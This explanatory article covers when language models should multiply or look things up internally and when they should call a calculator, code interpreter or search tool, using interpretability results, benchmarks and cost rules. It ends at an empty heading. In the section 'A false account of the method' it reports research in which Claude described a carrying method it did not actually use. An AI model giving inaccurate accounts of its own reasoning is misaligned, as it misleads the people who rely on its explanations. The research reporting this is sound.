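# When a language model should compute an answer itself and when it should call a tool

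## How a language model answers directly and how it calls a tool

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models, and people often ask them questions that have exactly one right answer, such as 4,817 × 6,392, which is 30,790,264. A model can get this answer in two ways. One is internal computation, in which the model works out the number using only its own network and the text it generates. The other is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request that other software, such as a calculator, executes, and then uses the result.

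A language model can multiply two numbers without extra software, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one. A calculator multiplies correctly, but the result will still be wrong if the model sends it the wrong numbers. In most current systems, the model chooses between the two methods while writing its reply.

### Tokens, sampling and chain of thought

Models read and write tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In the format guide that OpenAI (2025) published for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, where 17 stands for the digit 2. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models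 through Single-token Number Encodings* that tokenizers treat a number like any other word. They split a longer number from left to right into pieces that are in the vocabulary, so a tokenizer that takes up to three digits at a time turns 4817 into 481 and 7 rather than into thousands, hundreds, tens and units.

A forward pass is one run of the network over all the text so far. It gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub><t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the next token and x<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A model that answers a multiplication problem with only the product must therefore produce the leading digits first, even though long multiplication carries digits from right to left.

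The model can also write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. For the running example, these might be 4,817 × 6,000 = 28,902,000, then 1,445,100 for the 300, 433,530 for the 90 and 9,634 for the 2, and then their sum. Each line becomes input for the forward passes that follow, so the model no longer has to do everything at once, but the output is longer. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models multiplied and divided well only when they wrote out extensive reasoning, and a single calculation took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens.

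Written steps can still be wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows an attempt at 62 × 79 by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The partial products, 558 and 4,340, are both right, but the model adds them to 4,858 instead of 4,898. A chain of thought also doesn't always contain the working. In OpenAI's example for "2 + 2", it contains only a remark that this is simple arithmetic and that an answer is due, so the model produces the 4 in a forward pass without writing out a calculation. Both cases count as internal computation.

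The same question can get different answers because the system usually samples the next token, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the right digit has a probability of 0.8 at some point in the product, one attempt in five goes wrong there, and the tokens that follow are based on the wrong digit. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

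Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers store most numbers in such networks with limited precision, so rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each group varies with the load, which changes the order of additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference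 can change which one the model picks. With routines that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

For arithmetic this means that one correct product is weak evidence of ability. What matters is the share of correct answers over many attempts.

### The steps of a tool call

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The model only writes text, some of it in a form that other software recognizes as a request. Suppose an application offers a tool named `calculator` and a user asks for 4,817 × 6,392.

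The call begins with a description. Along with the question, the application sends the tool's name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and a specification of its inputs in JSON, a common text format for structured data. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, explains that these descriptions go into the instructions at the head of the prompt, in a syntax familiar from the model's training, and that developers pay for them as input tokens. The program behind the tool stays outside. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put this formally. A tool consists of a name n, documentation d, parameters p and an executable function e, and the model samples its output s from

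P<sub>M</sub>(s | q, (n<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>1</sub>), …, (n<sub>k</sub>, d<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>k</sub>)),

where q is the user's question and k the number of tools. The function e does not appear in the formula. If the description omits that a calculator rounds to ten digits, nothing else in the prompt supplies that fact.

Next the model starts either a tool call or an answer. Qwen3 opens every call with a special marker, so *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduces the decision to whether that marker is the most probable first token of the reply. The marker differs from model to model (*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, 2026). The gpt-oss models instead name the tool as the recipient in a message header, often after a short chain of thought.

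The decision to call a tool is a token prediction, so the wording of the prompt affects it. Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks with its chain of thought switched off. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or explore the same kind of code. Calls almost disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the prompt that shows how to format one. A call therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has judged the task too hard to do alone.

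Once the call is open, the model writes the arguments, token by token like any other text:

`{"expression": "4817 * 6392"}`

OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces the arguments to match the specification, but it doesn't check whether the values are correct. If the model swaps two digits and writes `4817 * 6329`, the request still matches the specification, and the calculator would correctly multiply the wrong numbers and return 30,486,793.

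The surrounding software stops generating text when it reaches another marker or the end of the message. It then reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the calculator and obtains 30790264. Developers run most tools in their own applications, but Anthropic runs some, including web search and code execution, on its servers.

The application then returns the result to the model by sending the whole conversation again, with the call and the result at the end. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call has a unique identifier that matches it to its result, and a flag signals an error. For gpt-oss, the application also sends back the chain of thought that preceded the call, because the model may need it to continue. In the notation of Hallinan and colleagues, the model then samples from P<sub>M</sub>(s′ | q, T, c, r), where T is the set of tools, c the call and r the result. It may write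 "30,790,264" and finish, or make another call, which repeats the cycle.

The calculator did only the multiplication. The model chose the tool, wrote the expression and read the result, and it can go wrong at each step. Kreitner and colleagues also observe that a tool guarantees a correct calculation, but the model must still identify and construct the operation, then wait for the result. The expression is easy to write when the question is a bare product. If the question describes 4,817 crates of 6,392 screws each, of which a customer returns a twentieth, most of the difficulty is in writing the right expression, which the calculator does not help with.

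Developers can also decide for the model whether it calls a tool. OpenAI's default setting lets the model call any number of tools, including none. Other settings require at least one call, force a call to a particular tool, or forbid calls. Forbidding calls is also useful in research, because it shows what a model can do without tools.

### Calculators, code interpreters and search

Early work on tool use included tools for finding answers. Toolformer, a model that Schick and colleagues trained in 2023, could call both a calculator and a search engine. A model can rely on the results of some kinds of tool more than those of others.

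A calculator takes an expression and returns its value. It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, but the output may not be exact. For example, a calculator with limited precision will round a 23-digit product. Limited precision has no practical effect on an eight-digit product like 30,790,264, where the remaining risk is that the expression is wrong.

A code interpreter runs a program that the model writes. The gpt-oss models, for example, were trained with a Python tool that keeps its variables from one call to the next and times out after 120 seconds. A code interpreter can multiply two numbers as a calculator does, but it can also sort a list, simulate a process or repeat a step ten thousand times. The model may make mistakes in the program, however. To add the squares of the numbers from 1 to 5, a correct Python program uses `range(1,6)`, because Python leaves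 out the upper limit, and prints 55. If the model writes `range(1,5)` instead, the program prints 30, and Python reports no error because the code is still valid.

Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, from the web or from a collection of documents. A retrieval tool may work as designed and still return text that is false, outdated or irrelevant. Hallinan and colleagues call search engines intrinsically opaque because even their makers cannot predict how they will handle every query. They give the example of two question-answering tools that are asked how long a person with flu is contagious. One tool, citing the forum Reddit and a campaign group's site, answers that most people are contagious for five to seven days after symptoms appear. The other cites the *American Journal of Epidemiology* and adds that people are also contagious for about a day before symptoms start, which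 matters to someone deciding whether to visit a relative. Neither answer comes with a proof, so the model has to weigh the sources, which it does not have to do with a calculator's output.

### Three questions about the model's own abilities

A language model needs a tool to send an email or look up today's weather, because the network can't do either by itself. When a model could either answer directly or call a tool, the choice depends on what that particular model can do. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such cases by three questions that a model would have to answer about itself. The examples below come from When2Tool, the paper's test collection, which is built around those questions.

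| Question | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 |
| Do I know this? | The capital of France | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty recorded only in the tool's database |
| Can I carry out these steps reliably? | The output of `print(2+3)` | The number of steps from 27 to 1, halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 (there are 111) |

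The questions call for different kinds of judgment. A model cannot work out the date of an invented treaty by reasoning, so without the tool it can only guess or admit that it does not know. In the last row, the model has all the information and each step is trivial, but one mistake in 111 steps can make the result wrong. Large multiplications fall between these cases. Whether a model can answer 4,817 × 6,392 at once depends on its computing capacity. If it writes out the partial products, it must instead carry out each step correctly, which Qwen3-8B failed to do on 62 × 79.

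The running example also falls between the difficulty levels in When2Tool, whose medium calculator tasks use three-digit numbers and whose hard ones start at a billion. Whether it needs a tool depends on the model, since a smaller model may need one for a question that a larger model can safely answer alone. When Sun and colleagues ran all their tasks without tools, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 37.0% of those they had labelled easy, and the much larger Qwen3-32B answered 82.8%.

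A model can misjudge whether it needs a tool in two ways. Tool underuse is answering directly when the model could not reliably answer that question without the tool. Tool overuse is calling a tool when the model would have answered correctly without it. A single transcript rarely shows whether either has occurred. If a model sends 4,817 × 6,392 to a calculator, the transcript contains the right product but not the answer the model would have given alone. An evaluator has to ask for that answer more than once, because sampling can change it from one attempt to the next.

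## How models do arithmetic internally and where errors enter

Whether a model needs a calculator for 4,817 × 6,392 depends on how accurately it multiplies without one. Researchers have traced how several models add small numbers within a single forward pass. They know much less about how models do multiplication, where errors are far more common.

### How a network adds two numbers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from the two numbers in a sum to the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Both parts add their results to the model's internal state, a list of numbers that the model uses to compute the probabilities of the next token.

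Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers. After they trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then read off a provisional answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exact but often within 10 of the correct sum. The network was approaching the answer in stages, which it would not need to do if it were recalling a memorized sum.

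Two kinds of signal produced the final answer. For 15 + 93, some parts of the network made all numbers near 108 more likely. Other parts did the same for every number with the right remainder, such as all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. These effects rise and fall regularly along the number line, so Zhou and colleagues used Fourier analysis to split them into waves of different lengths, which they call Fourier features. Long waves indicate the rough size of the answer, and short waves, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, indicate remainders. The model outputs 108 because that number is near the estimate and at the peaks of the short waves.

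To test whether the network depends on the waves, the researchers filtered them out. Removing the long waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the short waves from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Filtering long waves from attention or short waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In GPT-2-XL, then, the MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer and attention mainly supplied the remainders.

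Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a shape that holds both kinds of information. They tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The internal state for a number a closely followed a combination of these terms:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

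The term a grows steadily with the number, while each cosine and sine pair goes once around a circle every T numbers. The term and any one pair together trace a helix. A model can add by rotating around such a circle. With T = 10, the number 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. Their sum, 432 degrees, is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced the internal state for that number with the helix for the original one. This shifted the output towards the original answer 86% as much as restoring the real internal state did. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was 66%, and a general-purpose statistical summary did better than the helix. The helix therefore explains addition well but leaves out something that models use in other calculations.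 GPT-J also worked differently from GPT-2-XL. Its attention mostly moved the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and its MLPs in layers 14 to 18 computed the sum.

### A false account of the method

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, extends a study of two-digit addition from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a more readable imitation made of "features", units that often respond to one recognizable property. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced which others on a particular prompt.

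For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B.

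The researchers then asked Claude how it had reached 95. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the attribution graph for the same conversation showed the rough-size and last-digit paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe its own method.

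Attribution graphs are limited as evidence because they describe the imitation network, and the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. However, the researchers also changed features in the original model. In one text, Claude used the feature for "6 plus 9" to work out that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998, which is good evidence that the last-digit path affects the model's answers.

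An explanation written after an answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model calculated it, and confidence in the answer has to be tested separately. But a chain of thought written before the answer can contribute to the calculation, because later forward passes can use its steps.

### Why multiplication is harder

An estimate and the last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum if the estimate is less than 5 away from it, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. In the running example, rounding gives 4,800 × 6,400 = 30,720,000, and the last digit must be 4 because 7 × 2 = 14. But even if a model gets the first three digits right from its estimate, 10,000 numbers still fit the pattern 30,7??,??4.

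Computing the missing digits takes much more work in multiplication than in addition. Adding two n-digit numbers requires n single-digit additions, plus carries. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which makes n² products. Two four-digit numbers need 16 products, and two ten-digit numbers need 100. The products for the running example fall into the following columns.

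| Place | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×2 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 1×2 + 7×9 | 65 | 1 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 1×9 + 7×3 | 46 | 6 | 52 | 2 | 5 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 8×9 + 1×3 + 7×6 | 125 | 5 | 130 | 0 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 4×9 + 8×3 + 1×6 | 66 | 13 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×3 + 8×6 | 60 | 7 | 67 | 7 | 6 |
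| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last digit depends on only one of the 16 products of single digits, while the 9 in the ten-thousands place depends on 13 of them, through a chain of four carries. One of those carries is 13, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry greater than 1. A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps writes the 9 before the four digits to its right.

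Suppose the model gets 12 instead of 13 for the carry from the thousands column. The next column's total is then 78 instead of 79, so its digit is 8 instead of 9, and every other digit stays the same. The answer becomes 30,780,264, which is only 0.03% too low and has the right first and last digits, so it doesn't look wrong.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found errors of this kind when they gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, with no written working allowed. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed by 1.1% on average. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of its wrong digits were off by exactly one. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits were correctly odd or even, against about 44% expected by chance. This fits the idea that the network tracks some remainders more reliably than exact digits. But two smaller Qwen models showed the odd-even pattern more weakly,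 and the Llama and Gemma models did not show it.

An old check called casting out nines exposes the wrong product. It replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, which one can find by adding the number's digits until a single digit is left (a 9 counts as 0). The digits of 4,817 and 6,392 each add up to 20, which reduces to 2, so the product must reduce to 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of 30,790,264 add up to 31, which reduces to 4 as required. Those of 30,780,264 add up to 30, which reduces to 3, so that answer must be wrong. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9.

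Casting out nines can rule out an answer, but an answer that passes may still be wrong. About one in nine random wrong answers passes, and so does any answer that is correct except for two swapped digits, such as 30,970,264. The check also misses the mistyped tool call in which the model sends 6329 instead of 6392, because the calculator's answer, 30,486,793, reduces to 4, as the correct product does.

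### Accuracy by number of digits

Without written working, small models often get even short multiplications wrong. In the tests by Bolton and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 E2B correctly multiplied 40% of pairs of two-digit numbers, 2.6% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and 0.8% of pairs with one three-digit and one four-digit number. Qwen3.5-2B did better on pairs of three-digit numbers, getting 26.5% right. Problems with no carries were easier than problems of the same length with many carries.

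Some larger models can now multiply four-digit numbers, the size of the running example, without writing out any steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 such problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers don't present these figures as a ranking, partly because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Still, the range is wide enough that the number of digits alone is a poor guide to whether a model needs a calculator.

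Digit count is also a crude measure of difficulty, since 4,000 × 6,000 is far easier than 4,817 × 6,392. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, use a measure they call arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers).

The running example has eight digits, none of them zero, so its load is 8 × 8 = 64. For 4,000 × 6,000, the load is 8 × 2 = 16. The researchers tested models on 10,000 multiplications and fitted a curve for each model, P(correct) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(b₀ + b₁C)</sup>), where b₀ and b₁ are constants. The table shows the load at which each curve falls to 50% and the accuracy it predicts at a load of 64.

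| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | Accuracy at load 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 72% |

Load explains about half or more of the variation in results for most models. The remaining variation matters for single questions because two problems with the same load can differ a good deal in their carries. Balter and colleagues also presented the problems as images and audio. The models could recognize the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they multiplied them wrongly, so misreading the numbers was not the main problem.

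Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no mistakes up to a load of 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. It began to fail at around 360, for example on 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour, while they took minutes. This suggests that it wrote out its working at length, as in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues.

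Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 120 billion parameters. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. For each operation and each length from one to ten digits, the researchers set 50 problems and sampled 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every ordinary addition problem at least once.

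They also set problems in base 7, which has only the digits 0 to 6, so that a model must apply the usual procedures but carry at 7 instead of 10. Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. On average, 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. For one DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, the unsolved share rose from 6% at three digits to 74% at four. These scores are generous because one right answer in 32 attempts counts as success, and a user who doesn't know the answer would still have to pick it out.

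### How errors add up over many steps

A model that writes out its working can make an error at any step. If a procedure has N steps, each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the procedure succeeds with probability p<sup>N</sup>. For 200 steps, that is about 82% if p is 99.9% and about 13% if p is 99%. To get all 200 steps right 99% of the time, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 20,000 steps.

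The number of steps in multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. A model that gets each digit product right 99% of the time would get 85% of four-digit multiplications right but only 37% of ten-digit ones, ignoring errors in the additions.

Accuracy falls more steeply with problem size than this formula predicts. Balter and colleagues mention the independent-error model as a rough justification for their measure, and their results can be used to test it. For two numbers of equal length without zeros, the load is four times the number of digit products, so loads of 64 and 100 correspond to 16 and 25 products. The fitted curve for GPT-5.4 gives 68% accuracy at load 64. If each product failed independently at a constant rate, accuracy would be about 54% at load 100, where the curve gives less than 1%, and 91% for two-digit numbers, where it gives more than 99.9%. The curve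 is S-shaped by construction, so its ends are imprecise, but the gap is very large. The error rate per step probably rises as problems grow, perhaps because the model has to keep track of more digits and larger carries.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted errors into a model's previous steps and found that its later steps got worse. Written reasoning reduced this effect.

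Checking each step makes an error-free calculation more likely. Suppose a model gets each of 200 steps right 99% of the time, and a check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct step. If the model repeats every rejected step until one passes, only about 0.1% of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance of finishing without an error then rises from 13% to about 82%.

Liu and colleagues derived a general version of this calculation. Let r be the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt at a step, R the number of attempts allowed, and a the highest share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The probability that all N steps are right is then at least

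[(1 − r<sup>R</sup>)(1 − a)]<sup>N</sup>.

The term *r*<sup>*R*</sup> is the chance that every attempt at a step fails the check. It shrinks quickly with more attempts, but *a* doesn't, because it comes from errors the check doesn't detect. In the researchers' example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the accepted ones are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Checking therefore replaces the raw error rate in the formula with the rate of undetected errors, which may be far lower, but the exponent *N* remains.

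The derivation assumes that repeated attempts at the same step are independent, which may not hold if a model repeats the same misunderstanding. Liu and colleagues tested retries in their arithmetic experiments, though of whole answers instead of single steps. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Independent attempts with an 8% success rate would have reached about 93%, so its failures on these additions look like random errors. A larger DeepSeek model went from 14% to 84% on six-digit multiplication in base 7, where independent attempts would have passed 99%. These comparisons are rough because each test had 50 problems, but the larger model seems to fail on some multiplications nearly every time. The smaller model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

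Training a model to follow one written method doesn't necessarily help either. Balter and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on about 1,000 worked examples of each of three methods, such as column multiplication, and compared the results with the original model's answers. Across 432 comparisons, 113 answers changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Where the researchers could identify a recurring fault, the model had left out a partial product. Checking each line would miss that error, because every written line is correct.

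### What code adds within a token budget

A model's written working has to fit within a token limit. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens, and base-7 multiplications used 7,391 on average, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of tokens. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue from such limits that a code interpreter extends the range of problems a model can solve. They give two proofs, which depend on quite different premises.

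Lin and Xu's proof of "support expansion" concerns answers that a model can only guess without a tool. A model's empirical support is the set of texts that it writes with at least a small probability ε. Lin and Xu assume that a model with a tool can always ignore it, so it can still write anything it could write without one. They then consider a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, a black box that assigns each input a random string of m binary digits. A model with access to the oracle is certain to get the string, while a model without access must guess and succeeds with probability 2<sup>−m</sup>. If the string is long enough, the probability of writing the solution is below ε without the tool but stays above ε with it.

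This argument is sound for information that the model lacks, such as the date of an invented treaty recorded only in a database. It has little bearing on arithmetic, because every digit of 4,817 × 6,392 follows from the question. The proof also has a gap. It shows that a model with a tool can give some probability to every text-only solution, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. A model that nearly always calls its tool might not meet that threshold.

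The argument from token efficiency applies more directly to exact computation. It has four premises:

- A model with a tool can ignore it and use any written strategy that fits the budget.
- A repetitive procedure takes more tokens to write out as the problem grows, because the model must write every step.
- A program for the same procedure stays about the same length. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens.
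- The model has a fixed budget of B tokens, which covers the prompt, everything the model writes, and the tool's input and output.

So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits but the written procedure does not. Lin and Xu conclude that the model with the tool has strictly more strategies available.

The premise that a program keeps the same length is nearly true for multiplication. The model still has to write both numbers in the tool call, so the call grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the written working grows with the square of that number. The premise about written procedures holds only for a given method. Lin and Xu count two solutions as the same strategy only if they use the same core algorithm. A model that would run out of tokens using one method may still be able to solve the problem with another. For example, it could never write out every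 step of a loop that adds all the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

The theorem assumes a fixed token budget. Longer chains of thought raise that budget, so a model can solve larger problems before reaching the limit, but a large enough problem will still exceed any finite budget. If written multiplication of n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, a budget four times as large allows numbers with twice as many digits. The running example fits into a few lines, so the token limit is no reason to use a calculator for it. No realistic increase in budget would be enough for a search through ten million cases.

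Lin and Xu also compared models with and without a Python interpreter on competition mathematics. When both had several attempts, the model with the interpreter solved more problems, including ones that depended more on insight than on heavy computation. Token savings on long calculations therefore probably don't fully explain the interpreter's advantage.

This definition of feasibility also leaves out reliability. A strategy counts as feasible if the model has any chance of carrying it out within the budget. A written procedure of 200 steps may fit the budget easily and still fail 87% of the time, while an interpreter executes the same steps without error if the program is right. For calculations of moderate length, this difference in accuracy is a stronger reason to use code than the token limit.

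## When a tool call is worth making: need, benefit and cost

A model that usually multiplies 4,817 by 6,392 correctly may still need a calculator, depending on how reliable it has to be. Even if it needs one, the call may not improve the answer, or the improvement may be too small to justify the cost. Tool need, tool benefit and cost are therefore separate quantities, and a sensible decision depends on more than need.

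### Need depends on the model

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines tool need by experiment. A model answers the same question N times without tools, and it counts as needing a tool for that question if any of the answers is wrong. With N = 10 and a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.2 3B needed a calculator for 52.1% of 4,000 arithmetic problems, and Qwen3-8B for 14.4%. With a larger N, more questions count as needing a tool.

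In earlier datasets, human annotators or a strong AI judge gave each question one label for all models. Cheng and colleagues place two projects in this group: *SMART*, a training method that teaches models which steps of a solution depend on tools, and MetaTool, a test of whether models recognize that they need a tool. A MetaTool prompt reproduced in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) lists four reasons for using a tool: real-time or external data, specialized inputs or outputs, specialist tasks beyond the model's capabilities, and personalization for the user.

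A fixed label works for today's weather, which no model can know without looking it up, but not for tasks "beyond the model's capabilities", because capabilities differ between models. For example, any single label for the four-digit multiplications that Baherwani and colleagues set would be wrong for some of the models they tested.

Need also depends on conditions such as whether the model can write out its working. A need label therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, token limit and temperature.

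### A needed tool may not help

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measure need and benefit separately. Let s<sub>NT</sub>(x) be a model's score on question x without a tool and s<sub>AT</sub>(x) its score when it must use one, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if s<sub>NT</sub>(x) is below an acceptable level. The benefit of the tool is

Δ(x) = s<sub>AT</sub>(x) − s<sub>NT</sub>(x).

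The benefit can't exceed 1 − s<sub>NT</sub>(x), so when a model already answers perfectly, a tool call can't improve the answer and may make it worse. When Wu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b what it knew about "Sky Blue", it described the color and got a factuality score of 1. With a web search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It then wrote about the club, with several errors, and scored 0.58.

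Harmful calls can be nearly as common as helpful ones. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) examined 15,782 calls by a Qwen3 model that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. They made the model give an answer just before and just after each call. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% did not immediately change whether the answer was right, although some may have helped at a later step.

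### A rule for a single call

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p on its own and with probability q if it calls a tool. A wrong answer causes a loss L, and the call costs c in the same unit. The expected loss is (1 − p)L if the model answers directly and (1 − q)L + c if it calls the tool. Calling is better when

(1 − q)L + c < (1 − p)L,

which simplifies to

(q − p)L > c.

The gain in accuracy, multiplied by the loss from an error, must exceed the cost of the call.

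Whether a tool call is worth making depends on the cost of an error as well as on how much the tool improves accuracy. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a calculator, and each call costs $0.002. If an error costs $1, the call avoids an expected loss of 0.14 × $1 = $0.14, which is 70 times its price, so the model should use the calculator. If an error costs $0.01, the call avoids an expected loss of only $0.0014, which is less than its price, so the model should answer directly. The break-even point is an error cost of about 1.4 cents.

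*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for choosing which tools to give an agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps. Adding a tool is worthwhile if the expected gain in task value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ, the amount of task value equivalent to one unit of cost. If a right answer is worth L dollars more than a wrong one, then λ = 1/L and the two rules match.

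Their analysis shows why ranking tools by usefulness is not enough. Suppose one tool raises accuracy by 0.30 and costs $0.10, while another raises it by 0.10 and costs $0.01. If an error costs $0.20, the first tool avoids an expected loss of $0.06, which is less than its price, while the second avoids $0.02, which is more than its price. Only the second is worth calling, but a system that selected tools only by usefulness could not choose it without also choosing the first.

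Knowing the model's own accuracy isn't enough either. A $0.002 tool call that raises accuracy from 0.85 to only 0.851 is not worth making even when an error costs $1. Feng and colleagues make the general point that a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether an agent already has the tools it needs can still lead to the wrong decision once tools cost something.

Applying the rule to one call at a time can give the wrong answer when calls are useful only together. If a question requires two figures from two searches, the first search alone doesn't improve accuracy, so a model following the rule would skip it even if the two searches together were well worth the money. A better method is to compare stopping now with the best sequence of further calls. The rule also leaves out other options, such as admitting uncertainty or asking the user, which may be better than either an error or a call.

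### What a call costs

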